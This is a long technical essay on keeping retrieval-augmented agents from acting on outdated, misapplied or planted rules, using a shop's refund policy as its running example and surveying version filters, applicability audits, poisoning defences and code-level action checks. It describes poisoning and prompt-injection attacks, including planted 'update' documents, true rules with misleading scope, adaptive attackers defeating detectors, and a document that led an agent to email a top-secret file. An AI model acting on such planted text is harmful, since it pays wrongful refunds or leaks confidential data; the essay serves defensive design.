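French tax law has many cases like this, because a question about an earlier year depends on the law of that year. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026) reports that one article on tax-exempt income has had 94 versions. On 209 questions whose answers had changed over time, models given the version that applied on the relevant date named the right article and exact value 99.1% of the time. Given the current version instead, they scored close to zero. The questions were selected because the law had changed, so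 these scores don't measure accuracy on tax questions in general.

The shop can fix the third step by checking the rule's effective window against the date that determines whether the rule applies, here the purchase date, so the agent needs that date before it searches. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for Chinese government rules. Its users often leave out the year, the place or the type of applicant because they don't know that it affects the answer. When the evidence is insufficient, the system states what is missing. A refund agent can usually look up the purchase date in the order record, which is also safer than asking a customer who wants a refund.

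Filtering by date can do more harm than good if the dates are wrong. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim et al., 2026) compared several methods on 12,000 synthetic questions about laws, university regulations, company policies and terms of service. Some questions involved legacy exceptions, such as students who follow the pre-2021 graduation rules because they enrolled earlier. The scores below are for keyword search and range from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right documents are nearer the top of the first five results.

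| Method | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.21 |
| With a filter on effective dates | 0.17 |
| With dates as one part of the ranking | 0.28 |
| With a filter using the correct dates | 0.33 |

The filter was the worst method with the dates available to an ordinary system and the best with perfect ones. A filter that has the wrong date for a page removes the page entirely, whereas a ranking that has the wrong date only moves it down. The method that Nam and colleagues propose therefore uses a weighted score,

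score = (1 − α) × S + α × T,

where S is the similarity between question and document, and T is highest when the relevant date falls inside the rule's effective window and declines with distance from it. The weight α rises when the question mentions a date.

Wang and colleagues reject weights of this kind because an outdated rule with high similarity can still rank first despite a poor date score. A filter excludes the rule however similar it is. They also reject writing the version history into the text of each passage, because the model might overlook it and the store would have to re-index the old passages whenever a new version arrived. With separate fields, the store only has to update one link.

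Their system uses a compromise. Software extracts dates, issuers and scope when a document enters the store, and people review the results. The system uses a field to exclude documents only if the extraction is sufficiently confident. Otherwise the field only affects the ranking. If too little evidence remains, the system relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order, and if that fails too, it doesn't give an unsupported conclusion. Relaxing filters is reasonable for answering questions, but an agent that pays refunds shouldn't relax the filter on effective dates, since this could bring the 60-day page back into the results.

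On 200 questions over about 73,000 candidate documents, the system scored 97.7 out of 100, and Google's Gemini File Search, without added version rules, scored 88.1. The developers ran this comparison on their own product, and the two systems also used different models, indexes and answer formats. Eight of Gemini's answers scored zero because they were empty or had no citation, which accounts for up to four of the 9.6 points. Seven others cited sources but were wrong, including one that gave figures for counties when the question asked for a city's housing targets. The result supports the product as a whole but doesn't measure how much the filters contribute.

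### Ranking by date, overwriting and marking

Many stores have no approvals or effective windows, especially those where an agent keeps its own notes. Their developers mostly choose among three simpler methods: ranking the newest of the closest matches first, overwriting an old fact when a new version arrives, or keeping the old fact and marking it as superseded.

*StaleBench*, the benchmark in which plain similarity search favoured the stale version about half the time, compares all three. It tests 468 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The last two columns give the share of questions where the current fact ranked first after the experimenter scrambled either the timestamps or the order of arrival.

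| Method | Current fact first | Old and new both in top five | Current fact first, timestamps scrambled | Current fact first, arrival order scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46% | 97% | 46% | 46% |
| Rank the top two by date | 93% | 97% | 48% | 93% |
| Overwrite the old fact | 97% | 0% | 97% | 47% |
| Mark the old fact as superseded | 97% | 0% | 97% | 47% |

Ranking by date looks almost as good as the other methods in the first column, but it usually leaves the old fact in the prompt. When the prompt showed no dates, the model Qwen 2.5 14B answered 56% of the questions correctly with plain similarity search, 33% with date ranking and 98% with overwriting. Date ranking made the answers worse even though it greatly improved the search results. Reversing the order of the passages turned this loss into a gain, which fits Ouyang and colleagues' finding that a smaller Qwen model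 did far better when the newer passage came last. With another model, GLM-4.6, date ranking raised accuracy slightly, from 61% to 68%.

Printing the year beside each fact raised both models to at least 94% with every method in the table tested this way. This is more encouraging than the earlier results on dated documents. But the facts were single sentences, and the current version was nearly always present for comparison, so the result may not carry over to pages of policy. A date also doesn't help if the search returns only the old rule.

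Date ranking also works less well when a rule has changed several times. It put the current version first 97% of the time for facts with two versions, but only 53% of the time for the 45 facts with three or more. The method re-ranked only the two closest matches, which often did not include the current version.

Overwriting and marking avoid this problem, but both depend on identifying two texts as versions of the same rule. The methods in the table do this by matching the subject's full name. When later statements used short forms of the name, overwriting by exact match put the current fact first only 17% of the time. A rule store can avoid relying on names by giving the returns rule a fixed identifier and requiring every new version to use it.

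For rules, marking the old version as out of date is usually better than overwriting it. Marking keeps the 60-day page for auditors and for customers who bought in February, and it lets staff undo a mistake. In the benchmark it took about twice the storage, which hardly matters for a collection of policy documents. But the search has to use the marks. The memory system Graphiti correctly marked most old facts, yet its default search didn't use the marks and put the current fact first in 35% of 150 cases. When the experimenter changed the search to use them, it put the current fact first in 83%.

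An attacker can displace the genuine page under all three methods by planting one that has a recent date, arrives last and uses the identifier of the returns rule. Overwriting also destroys the genuine text, so the shop would need a backup to restore it. These methods are therefore safe only for documents that have already passed an admission check.

### Testing a store without telltale labels

Yadav's MemStrata store marks old facts by a fixed rule. It tries to reduce each statement to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "returns period", "is" and "60 days". If a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different object, the store ends the old statement's validity period and links it to the replacement. The search then considers only statements that are still valid. The store doesn't use a similarity threshold or a language model to decide which statement is current.

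The main tests covered 90 changes to software projects, such as a renamed function or a new time limit. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly with MemStrata, and 20% to 43% with plain similarity search. With plain search, the model often declined to answer. When it had to answer, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% with MemStrata. When Yadav removed only the supersession rule from the system, accuracy fell to about the level of plain search.

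In these tests, the old and new statements had to be identical except for the value that changed, and neither could contain words such as "old", "current", "deprecated" or "outdated". Anyone testing a rule store should consider the same restriction, because a model can use such labels to identify the current version even if the store does not record which one it is. Removing an "[OUTDATED]" label from an earlier benchmark lowered the accuracy of one similarity-based system by 14 points and of another by 18, but MemStrata's by only 4.

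At the shop, a tester would add "Customers may return items within 60 days" to the document store, then add the same sentence with 30, and ask for the returns period. The test also has to include realistic documents, since real policies carry dates and headings. But a document store that passes only when the text identifies the newer version will also treat a planted page as current if it is labelled as an update.

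Without labels, the order of arrival was the only clue to which statement was current. MemStrata used that order and plain search didn't, so plain search could not have done well. The comparison confirms that the supersession rule works, but not that it beats a search that uses reliable dates.

Yadav, whose company develops MemStrata, openly reports the system's main weakness. MemStrata recognised about 97% of changes written in the simple test format, but only about 44% in a set of messier sentences that Yadav set aside as flawed. Company policies are closer to the messier sentences. For example, a returns rule with exceptions for sale items doesn't reduce to one subject, one relation and one object. Staff can avoid relying on extraction by entering the replaced rule's identifier at approval.

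### True rules applied to the wrong case

A rule can be genuine, approved and in force, and still not apply. Suppose the shop gives business customers 60 days to return goods and everyone else 30. The page for business customers passes every version check, but the agent would be wrong to use it for a private customer.

*Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how often language models make this mistake when an attacker encourages it. In one example, most Android software uses the Apache 2.0 licence, but patches to the Linux kernel use GPLv2. After reading added documents about the kernel exception, a model gave GPLv2 as the licence for most Android software, although the documents limited that rule to kernel patches.

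The attacker could add two or three documents to the store but couldn't change the question, the existing documents or the model's instructions. The added documents were supposed to make only supported claims and to state the limits of their rules. Across 4,000 attempts on questions from four collections, three models gave the attacker's answer 47.1% of the time on average. This figure counts attempts as failures if the attack software didn't produce suitable documents. When the search returned every added document, the rate was 71.9%.

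Some of the documents did not meet the study's own conditions. When independent checks of 240 attempts counted only errors from fully valid documents, the rate was 36.1%. This lower figure is the better estimate of how often true rules with visible limits mislead these models. Both figures apply to documents written to mislead and to questions that all three models had answered correctly before the attack. They don't measure how often an ordinary collection of company rules misleads the models.

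Removing the misleading documents would not be a good solution, because other questions need them. Fan and colleagues tested 240 sets of documents with two questions each, one outside the rule's scope and one inside it. The models gave the attacker's answer to 70.8% of the out-of-scope questions and the correct answer to 84.7% of the in-scope ones. A filter based only on the documents can't get both right. The shop's agent likewise needs the 60-day page when a business customer writes.

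For 76.2% of the answers that matched the attacker's, the same model answered that the rule didn't apply when asked directly. A general reminder to consider scope helped only a little. Rewriting the documents to state the limits more clearly reduced errors from 70.8% to 22.6%, which suggests that policy authors can prevent some mistakes. For example, "Business customers may return goods within 60 days; all other customers have 30" is harder to misapply than a page that mentions business accounts only in its heading.

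### An applicability audit

Fan and colleagues then tested an audit that adds one model call before the answer. In the first call, the model identifies what is being asked, lists the rules in the retrieved documents with their stated scopes, and judges whether each rule applies. In the second call, it receives these judgements and an instruction to answer using only the rules marked as applicable.

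They compared the audit with other checks that had the same documents and the same limit on resources, over 720 evaluations.

| Check | Attacker's answer given | Accuracy on legitimate questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Screening each passage | 67.6% | 82.9% |
| Fact-checking | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| Judging the documents as a set | 40.1% | 76.1% |
| Checking alignment with the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
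| Applicability audit | 16.4% | 82.1% |

Fact-checking hardly helped because the documents were mostly true. The audit lowered accuracy on legitimate questions by three points and raised the average number of tokens from about 2,900 to 5,000. The audit is probably worthwhile for a refund, but an agent that answers thousands of simple questions a day may need to reserve it for requests that lead to a payment.

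The benefit of judging whether a rule applies depends on making the final answer follow that judgement. When the models judged applicability but could ignore those judgements in the final answer, the error rate was 52.7%. Telling an agent to "consider whether each rule applies" is therefore much less effective than removing inapplicable rules before it decides.

The paper also gives a conditional guarantee that no inapplicable rule can contribute to an accepted answer. It makes four assumptions:

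- The system records every use of a rule that affects the answer, with the correct rule and scope.
- The check never marks an inapplicable use as applicable.
- Only uses marked as applicable enter the reasoning that the system accepts.
- The answer relies on nothing except that reasoning.

If the check returns "unknown", the system leaves the rule out, so uncertainty doesn't break the guarantee. But leaving the rule out can block a legitimate answer. To preserve legitimate answers, the check must approve every warranted use.

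The conclusion follows almost immediately from these four assumptions, so the guarantee is mainly useful as a list of places where a real system can fail. The tested audit is not certain to meet any of them, because a language model extracts the scopes, judges them and follows the instruction. When Fan and colleagues replaced the automatic extraction and judgements with human-checked ones, errors fell from 16.4% to 5.4%. Most of the audit's errors therefore come from reading and judging the rules, which clearly written scopes should make easier.

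In a separate set of 1,000 attempts, attackers who adapted to the audit raised the error rate from 12.1% to 24.1% with their strongest combined strategy. The audit was also weaker than the best of five published defences against ordinary false documents, leaving an error rate of 28.9% under the attack from *PoisonedRAG*, compared with 12.1% for that defence. Against true rules with misleading scope, the audit did better, leaving 11.9% compared with 21.8% for the same defence. A store exposed to both kinds of planted text therefore needs more than one check.

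### What each check misses

Version checks and applicability checks use different information, so they miss different errors. The table shows how each would handle a request from a private customer who bought a lamp from the shop in March and writes on day 45.

| Passage that gives 60 days | Version check | Applicability check |
|---|---|---|
| Old returns page with an end date of 28 February | Catches it | Misses it if the page covers all customers and gives no dates |
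| Current page for business customers | Misses it | Catches it if the page states whom it covers |
| Old returns page with no end date, replaced by a separate notice | Misses it | Misses it |
| Planted page for all customers that a reviewer approved | Misses it | Misses it |
| Planted page for business customers that a reviewer approved | Misses it | Catches it for this customer |

Neither check catches an exception that is stated separately from the rule. If the current returns page allows returns for 30 days and a separate page excludes clearance goods, the agent may refund a clearance lamp on day 10 because the search did not return the exclusion. The shop can prevent this by keeping exceptions in the same chunk as the rule, or by linking the pages so that retrieving one also retrieves the other.

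An applicability check can also fail if the facts it uses are false. A private customer who writes "I bought this for my company" could lead the agent to apply the 60-day business rule without planting anything in the knowledge base. The agent should take the customer type from the account record, as it takes the purchase date from the order.

Sometimes two passages pass both checks and still lead to different actions. If the lamp is faulty, the current returns page may rule out a refund after 30 days while the current warranty page allows one for a year. Both rules are in force and cover the customer, so the agent can't use dates or scope to decide which one to follow.

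## Handling retrieved passages that disagree

Retrieved passages can still disagree after a search has filtered them by version and scope, and many stores have no dates or scopes to filter by. Researchers have developed several ways to decide which passages to trust, nearly all of them to defend against attackers. Some methods look for abnormal passages or for groups of suspiciously similar ones. Others compare the passages with what the model learned in training, or take the answer that most passages support. An outdated rule can get past all of these methods, and a majority vote may even select it over its replacement.

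### Looking for abnormal rules

Solanki and colleagues built a detector to protect their 60-rule store, where one planted rule had reached the model for 85% of commands. The search returns ten candidates instead of three, and the detector works down the list until it has accepted three. It runs two tests on each candidate's embedding and rejects any rule that fails either test.

One test uses a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns only from normal examples. It draws a boundary around the embeddings of the genuine rules and rejects anything outside. The other test uses the store's three categories: workflow, rules of engagement and vehicle capabilities. For a candidate rule r, the detector finds the distance d(r, c) to the nearest stored rule in each category c, and calculates

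spread(r) = max d(r, c) − min d(r, c),

where the maximum and minimum are over the three categories. A genuine workflow rule is close to the workflow category and further from the others, so its spread is large. The planted rules in this study resembled all three categories about equally, so their spread was small. Genuine rules scored above 0.20 and planted ones below 0.15, and the experimenters set the cutoff at 0.17.

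The detector rejected all 24 planted rules and none of the 60 genuine ones. Even when planted rules made up a quarter of the store, none reached the model, which the paper reports as 100% context integrity. The detector's tests don't call a language model, so they added only about 7 ms per mission.

These results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against other attacks. Solanki and colleagues chose the cutoff from the gap between the genuine and planted rules, then reported results on the same rules. All the planted rules also came from one attack method, and the spread test relies on a property of that method, which an attacker who adapts to the detector could avoid. Solanki and colleagues argue that the boundary test would still catch a rule written to resemble a single category, but they leave such attacks, and adaptive attacks in general, to future work.

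It is also unclear how much the spread test contributes. A one-class support vector machine alone caught all 24 planted rules with one false alarm. Failing either test is enough for rejection, so adding the spread test can't remove a false alarm. The improvement must therefore come from a different boundary setting.

An outdated rule would look normal to this detector. If it was in the store at startup, it is one of the examples of normal rules that the detector learned from. Its distance to its own category is zero, because the nearest stored rule is itself. The shop's 60-day page would therefore almost certainly pass both tests for as long as it stayed in the store.

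Genuine rules added later are at greater risk of being rejected because the detector trains only once, at startup. The study measured false alarms only on rules the detector had trained on. If the shop started renting out equipment and added a rule about it, the detector might reject the rule as abnormal. The detector permanently deletes every rule it rejects, so a false alarm would cause drift.

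### Clusters and the model's own knowledge

In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe *TrustRAG* (2025) as grouping retrieved passages by their embeddings to find sets of near-copies, which an attacker may have planted together. The method measures word overlap within each group to avoid discarding genuine passages. The model then compares the remaining passages with its internal knowledge and resolves any conflicts.

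Clustering works poorly against a single planted passage because there are no near-copies to group it with. In tests without the step where the model assesses the passages, attacks succeeded 19% to 32% of the time when a fifth of the passages were planted, but only 2% to 12% of the time when the share was larger.

Successive versions of a rule also look like near-copies. The shop's 60-day and 30-day pages differ by one number, so they would fall into the same group and overlap almost completely. A filter that discarded the group would remove the current rule along with the old one.

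Checking passages against the model's own knowledge helps little with private company rules, because the model has never seen them. Tests on general-knowledge questions overstate how useful such checks would be for a rule store. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 82% to 94% of the questions correctly without any documents. Their defence, ShieldRAG, also draws on the model's knowledge, and removing that part raised attack success on one question collection from 5% to 14%.

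A model may have learned a company's rule in training if the rule was on a public website for years, but it probably learned the old version. If that version gave the 60-day period, the check would count against the shop's new 30-day page.

The check is also weak against planted text presented as an update, because the model may be able to recall the earlier rule but not determine whether it has changed. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) suggest in *DenialRAG* that this is why CorruptRAG, which uses such text, remained effective on newer models. With one planted document and no defence, CorruptRAG succeeded 69% to 91% of the time on GPT-5.5, compared with 29% to 57% for four other attacks.

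### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence with a mathematical guarantee against planted passages. The model answers the question from each passage separately, then the system combines the answers. A planted passage, however persuasive, can corrupt only the answer based on it.

When there is a fixed list of possible answers, such as "refund" and "refuse", the system combines them by majority vote. Suppose the search returns k passages and the attacker wrote at most k′ of them. The attacker can't change the result if, among the other k − k′ passages,

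votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > k′,

because k′ planted passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up.

For open-ended answers, one version of RobustRAG counts keywords. It counts each keyword once per answer, keeps those that appear in at least min(αn, β) answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from them. Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer, and for short questions α is 0.2 and β is 3. With ten answers, a keyword needs two appearances, so a single planted passage can't introduce "60" by itself. With five or fewer, one appearance is enough, and the model receives both "30" and "60" without their counts. These settings were for searches that return ten passages, and a store with only a few passages on each rule would need stricter ones.

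A certified bound guarantees that the quality of the answer to a particular question will not fall below a stated level as long as there are no more than k′ planted passages, whatever they contain. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the question, whereas an ordinary test covers only the attacks that somebody tried.

Accuracy measured under attack and certified accuracy can differ widely. On a set of questions about recent events, Mistral 7B with RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and 72% under each of two attacks that planted one passage in ten. Xiang and colleagues could certify correct answers for only 38% of the questions. For the rest, they couldn't rule out that some attack would succeed. These questions are a better stand-in for company rules than most question sets, because the model answered only 8% of them correctly without retrieved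 passages.

The guarantee requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. When five of ten passages were planted, certified accuracy was zero. Xiang and colleagues designed the method with web search in mind, where many sites may answer the same question. A well-kept rule store may have only one current page on each point.

Processing passages separately also causes trouble when a rule and its exception are in different passages. If a customer returns a clearance lamp on day 10, the page with the 30-day rule supports a refund, and the page that excludes clearance goods supports a refusal. A vote shouldn't decide between them, because the exception qualifies the rule. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages and left those that do to future work.

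### A vote on the returns period

Suppose the customer bought the lamp in March, so the correct period is 30 days, and each retrieved passage gets one vote.

| Passages retrieved | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 60 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four current, one planted | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| One current, three old copies | 1 | 3 | 60 days |
| One current, one planted | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Two current, one old, one planted | 2 | 2 | Tie |

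In the first row, the shop states the 30-day period on its returns page, in its terms of sale, in its customer questions and in its staff guide. These genuine passages lead by four votes to none, so the margin rule guarantees that the planted page loses, as would any other single planted passage.

In the second row, the shop has updated only its returns page, and the other three documents still give 60 days. The agent therefore pays a refund that the current rule forbids. The old rule now leads by two votes, so no single additional passage can change the result, even another page with the correct period. The shop would need three more current pages to win the vote, or it could correct the three old ones.

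RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it only limits the number of passages written by an attacker, and the shop wrote all four. In the last row, the old page and the planted page support the same answer, so the attacker needs to plant fewer pages when the shop has left an outdated one in place.

The number of copies is a poor measure of support when they all come from one decision. The shop could group its pages by rule version and give each version one vote. The second row would then be a tie, which effective dates could settle. Grouping would also stop an attacker from winning the vote by planting many copies of the same page.

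*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that takes passage ranking into account. The model answers from each passage separately, and a second model marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of passages with no contradictions between them, and if several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. With GPT-4o-mini on recent-events questions, accuracy was 76% without an attack and 70% when an attacker had planted the top-ranked of ten passages. Without the defence, the figures were 77% and 49%.

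Its main guarantee is that the chosen set will very probably contain no planted passage. This assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt, that the second model rarely misjudges contradictions, and that the number of passages is large. The method still prefers a larger set to a higher-ranked one, so it would choose three old copies over one current page even if the current page ranked first.

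The two papers differ on whether rank is evidence of reliability. Xiang and colleagues ignore rankings and timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. *ReliabilityRAG* uses rank because search engines have long experience keeping manipulated pages out of top positions. Xiang and colleagues' caution suits a rule store better if the store ranks passages only by similarity, because planted text can easily be written to score high. Ranking by approvals and effective dates is safer than ranking by similarity alone.

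### Adding more correct passages

Attacks become less effective when the store holds more passages with the correct answer. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and added correct passages to five question collections. On one collection, the success rate of the attack from *PoisonedRAG* fell from 62% to 11% with a medium number of extra passages and to 3% with a large number. A version of CorruptRAG remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

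In a rule store, this defence of repeating a rule in more documents helps only if staff or software can change all the copies together. If the shop states its returns period in ten documents and updates only the main page when the period changes, it has one current passage and nine old ones.

### Comparing the defences

The same benchmark tested seven defences. Methods that try to detect planted text had a negligible effect on most attacks. Methods that adjust the prompt or the search gave limited protection against attacks meant to produce a specific wrong answer. Combining detection with changes to the prompt or the system gave the best protection, but it was still partial.

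Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences on newer models. The table gives their results for the version of CorruptRAG that presents a false answer as an update, with one planted document. Each range covers three question collections.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, GPT-5-mini | Attack success, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66–83% | 80–91% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before searching | 61–84% | 74–94% |
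| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be sceptical of passages | 19–45% | 16–37% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters passages and checks them against the model's knowledge | 59–62% | 69–74% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile passages with its own knowledge | 52–77% | 4–8% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from passages separately and combines the answers | 10–29% | 12–33% |

AstuteRAG was the best defence on GPT-5.2 and one of the worst on GPT-5-mini, so an organisation that changes its model needs to retest its defence. The test counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, so it may have counted some responses that mentioned the answer only to reject it. Low attack success is not enough for a rule store, because a defence that ignored every claimed update would do very well in this table but would reject every genuine rule change.

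Wei and colleagues ranked the defences differently. In their test on one of the same question collections, with Llama 3.1 8B and a single planted passage, TrustRAG reduced attack success from 22% to 3% and RobustRAG reduced it to 15%. When Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the attack from *PoisonedRAG* with the same model and collection, TrustRAG reduced attack success only from 56% to 47%, while RobustRAG reduced it to 17%. The two teams used different planted texts and may have implemented the defences differently, so neither ranking is a safe basis for choosing a defence.

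Attack success also depends on the number of planted passages. When Wei and colleagues planted five for each question and retrieved five, attack success against RobustRAG rose to 58%, as expected for a defense that assumes most retrieved passages are genuine. It rose to 13% against TrustRAG and 5% against ShieldRAG. ShieldRAG generates an answer from each passage, then searches for more evidence about each answer, excluding the passages that produced it. This helps only if the store has other passages on the point. ShieldRAG took almost five times as long as an undefended system, compared with 3.4 times for RobustRAG and about twice for TrustRAG.

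Tests with few planted passages are common. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a more recent aggregation method, retrieves eight passages by default and plants one of them (a fifth, rounded down).

Few comparisons involve disagreement without an attacker. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes one with 100 questions on which real web pages disagreed. GPT-4o-mini gave the exact reference answer 48% of the time without a defence, 50% with AstuteRAG or the first stage of TrustRAG, 56% with ReliabilityRAG and 59% with the paper's own method. With so few questions, many of these differences could be due to chance, and the test didn't separate outdated pages from other causes of disagreement. Still, the gains are much smaller than those the same defences often achieve against planted text.

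*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems from threats including data leaks. Of these, 108 (92%) reported that their defence improved protection. Only 48 papers gave little cause for concern about how well they had tested their defence against adaptive attackers, who change their attack in response to it. The survey found that such attackers routinely defeat defences that had seemed to work. In one case, they caused a detector to miss about 96% of planted documents.

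Papers on poisoning, prompt injection and source attribution did somewhat better than the rest, and about half of them raised little concern on this point. But Liu and colleagues rated only one of the 118 papers as low concern for independence, because researchers nearly always test their own defences against attacks they implemented themselves.

Wei and colleagues tested an attacker who knew their filter's thresholds and could revise the planted documents up to ten times per question. Attack success against ShieldRAG rose modestly, from 20% to 27%, but the attacker could not see the system's final answers. They left testing a stronger attacker who can see those answers to future work.

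### Ranking sources, asking a person or declining to act

The best response depends on why the passages disagree. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) makes this point about evaluating answers, since some conflicts call for a balanced summary and others for a decisive correction. An agent that issues refunds can't just summarise both sides, so it has to follow one rule, pass the case on or leave it undecided.

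Ranking sources by authority works when the organisation has already decided which one prevails. For example, the shop could state that its terms of sale override its list of customer questions. The agent can then act immediately, without extra processing for each request. But staff have to maintain the ranking, and the agent must read it from a protected record, because an attacker can label a planted page as authoritative.

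A high-ranking source can also be the outdated one. If the shop updates its returns page but not its higher-ranked terms of sale, the ranking always selects the old returns period. Ranking by source also doesn't help when both versions come from the same source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a passage's relevance by a score for the reliability of its source. Two versions from the same policy folder would presumably get the same reliability score, so their order would still depend on their similarity to the question.

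The agent should ask a person when both rules are in force and nobody has decided which prevails, as with a faulty lamp that the returns page excludes and the warranty page covers. Asking is worthwhile when

p × L > h,

where p is the chance that the agent would choose the wrong rule, L is the loss from that mistake and h is the cost of asking. Suppose a staff check costs €4 and the agent would be wrong 5% of the time. For a €60 lamp, the expected loss is €3, so the agent should act on its own. For a €900 sofa it is €45, so the agent should ask. These figures are invented, and the calculation suits outdated rules better than planted ones, because an attacker can choose the requests on which the agent is most likely to be wrong.

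The customer also has to wait for an answer, and too many cases can overload the staff. As with a replacement awaiting approval, the shop can limit the number of cases by sending staff only the conflicts that change the outcome.

Declining to act is appropriate when a mistake would be hard to undo and nobody with authority is available. The agent should leave the request open and tell the customer so. Refusing the refund is itself a decision, because it applies the 30-day rule and may deny the customer money that the shop owes. *Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates whether the model's own knowledge and the retrieved text are reliable, and abstains if neither is. For a private company rule, the agent would have to follow the documents or stop.

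An attacker may want the agent to refuse to answer. In the 2025 benchmark, three attacks designed to cause refusals succeeded 59% to 87% of the time on one question collection. If the shop's agent declined whenever two passages disagreed, one planted page could block every refund request on which it contradicted the genuine rule. Sending these cases to staff limits the harm, because a person can investigate the page and remove it.

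Once a person has settled a conflict between two genuine rules, the shop's staff should correct the pages through the normal approval process so that the same conflict doesn't recur. They shouldn't just leave the decision in the agent's memory as a precedent.

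## Checking the action before it takes effect

Some wrong rules will get past the approval process, the search and the comparison of conflicting passages. An action check can still stop a wrongful refund, because software outside the agent tests the tool call before any money moves.

### Why the check works whatever the agent has read

A planted page does harm only by changing what the model decides. Code that compares two dates never reads the page, so no wording on it can change the result. It also makes no difference whether the 60-day period came from an attacker, from an old page or from the model's own invention. The check adds a factor to the earlier equation:

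P(wrong action takes effect) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on, given retrieved) × P(check permits it, given proposed).

Stating a rule in the agent's prompt is much weaker than enforcing it in code. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested agents that were allowed to unlock something only when seven conditions held. When the prompt listed all seven and told the agent to inspect the situation first, attacks still succeeded 25% of the time on average, and the models failed to unlock in 17% of legitimate cases. A guard written in code blocked all 5,550 unauthorised proposals and allowed all 3,960 authorised ones.

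A guard's perfect score is less surprising when the guard contains the rule that defines a correct answer. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) acknowledges that its main result has this problem. The researchers therefore wrote a separate policy that was given only the proposed action and the permissions that action needed. This policy also let no unauthorised action through, even when an attacker had poisoned the agents' memory. The result offers some reassurance, but it is not an independent test because the same group wrote both policies.

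*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states two conditions for a guarantee. Every relevant action must pass through the check, and the facts given to the check must be true. If the shop's agent can also reach the payment service by running a script, a check on the refund tool won't help. If the check takes the purchase date from the agent's message, a misled agent can supply a false one. The agent must also be unable to edit the check. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a cloud platform that interprets its policies outside the environment where the agent runs.

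### Fixed rules in code

For a refund, the shop's check could require that:

- the time since purchase is no longer than the returns period for that purchase;
- the amount is no more than the price paid, less anything already refunded;
- the money goes back to the original payment method.

The order record supplies the purchase date, price and payment method, and a protected table supplies the returns period. For the lamp bought on 10 March, the table gives 30 days and the request comes on day 45, so the check blocks the refund. If the shop kept the old period for earlier purchases, the table gives 60 days for the lamp bought on 20 February, and the refund goes through.

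When the software blocks a call, it can tell the agent what was wrong so that the agent can try again. Palumbo and colleagues turned the rules of a simulated airline and retailer into code, including the retailer's rules on where refunds may go, and tested three models from late 2025 and early 2026. The check blocked at least one call in 131 of 1,368 retail trials, and the agents still completed the task in 108 of those. Average task success rose from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer and from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline. These tests had no attacker. The agents made ordinary mistakes, such as trying to send refunds to the wrong place, and the check gave them a chance to correct these. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) makes the same case for small Python functions that read only a tool call and the database.

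A language model that writes these rules by turning a policy document into code can introduce errors. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), automatic tests that use no language model repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for a simulated airline and 13% for a retailer. One generated rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, which blocked the two tools that identify customers. Others depended on information that the tool they applied to doesn't receive.

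With the surviving rules in place, the share of account-changing calls that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The check takes microseconds. But a model that translates a policy can also leave out a clause, and the check then allows every call the missing rule would have blocked. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that each requirement in the written policy has at least one rule in the code, and that each rule has a basis in the policy.

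### Rules about where information came from

Some actions are harmful only because of what led to them. An agent might be allowed to email a supplier a summary of a public report but not of a confidential one, and the call to the email tool can look the same in both cases. Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the later events it could have influenced. It labels outside material as untrusted and certain files as sensitive, and passes both labels along the links. A rule can then block any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted and sensitive material.

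The links record possible influence, so the system doesn't have to work out why the model acted. Once a model has read an untrusted document, the system treats everything the model does afterwards in that conversation as depending on that document.

The paper, which first circulated in February 2026, tested this with an agent that had an email tool and files at four levels of secrecy. A user asked for a summary of a document about an outside company. The document contained planted text meant to make the agent send a top-secret file to an outside address. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent the file in all five trials. With FORGE, it sent the file in none of the five trials under any of three policy settings, and it still sent a legitimate internal email every time. Five trials would be too few to measure a model's behaviour, but the small number matters less here because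 the rules had to block the email whenever the agent tried to send it.

A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results an agent's tools return. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and in every condition the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

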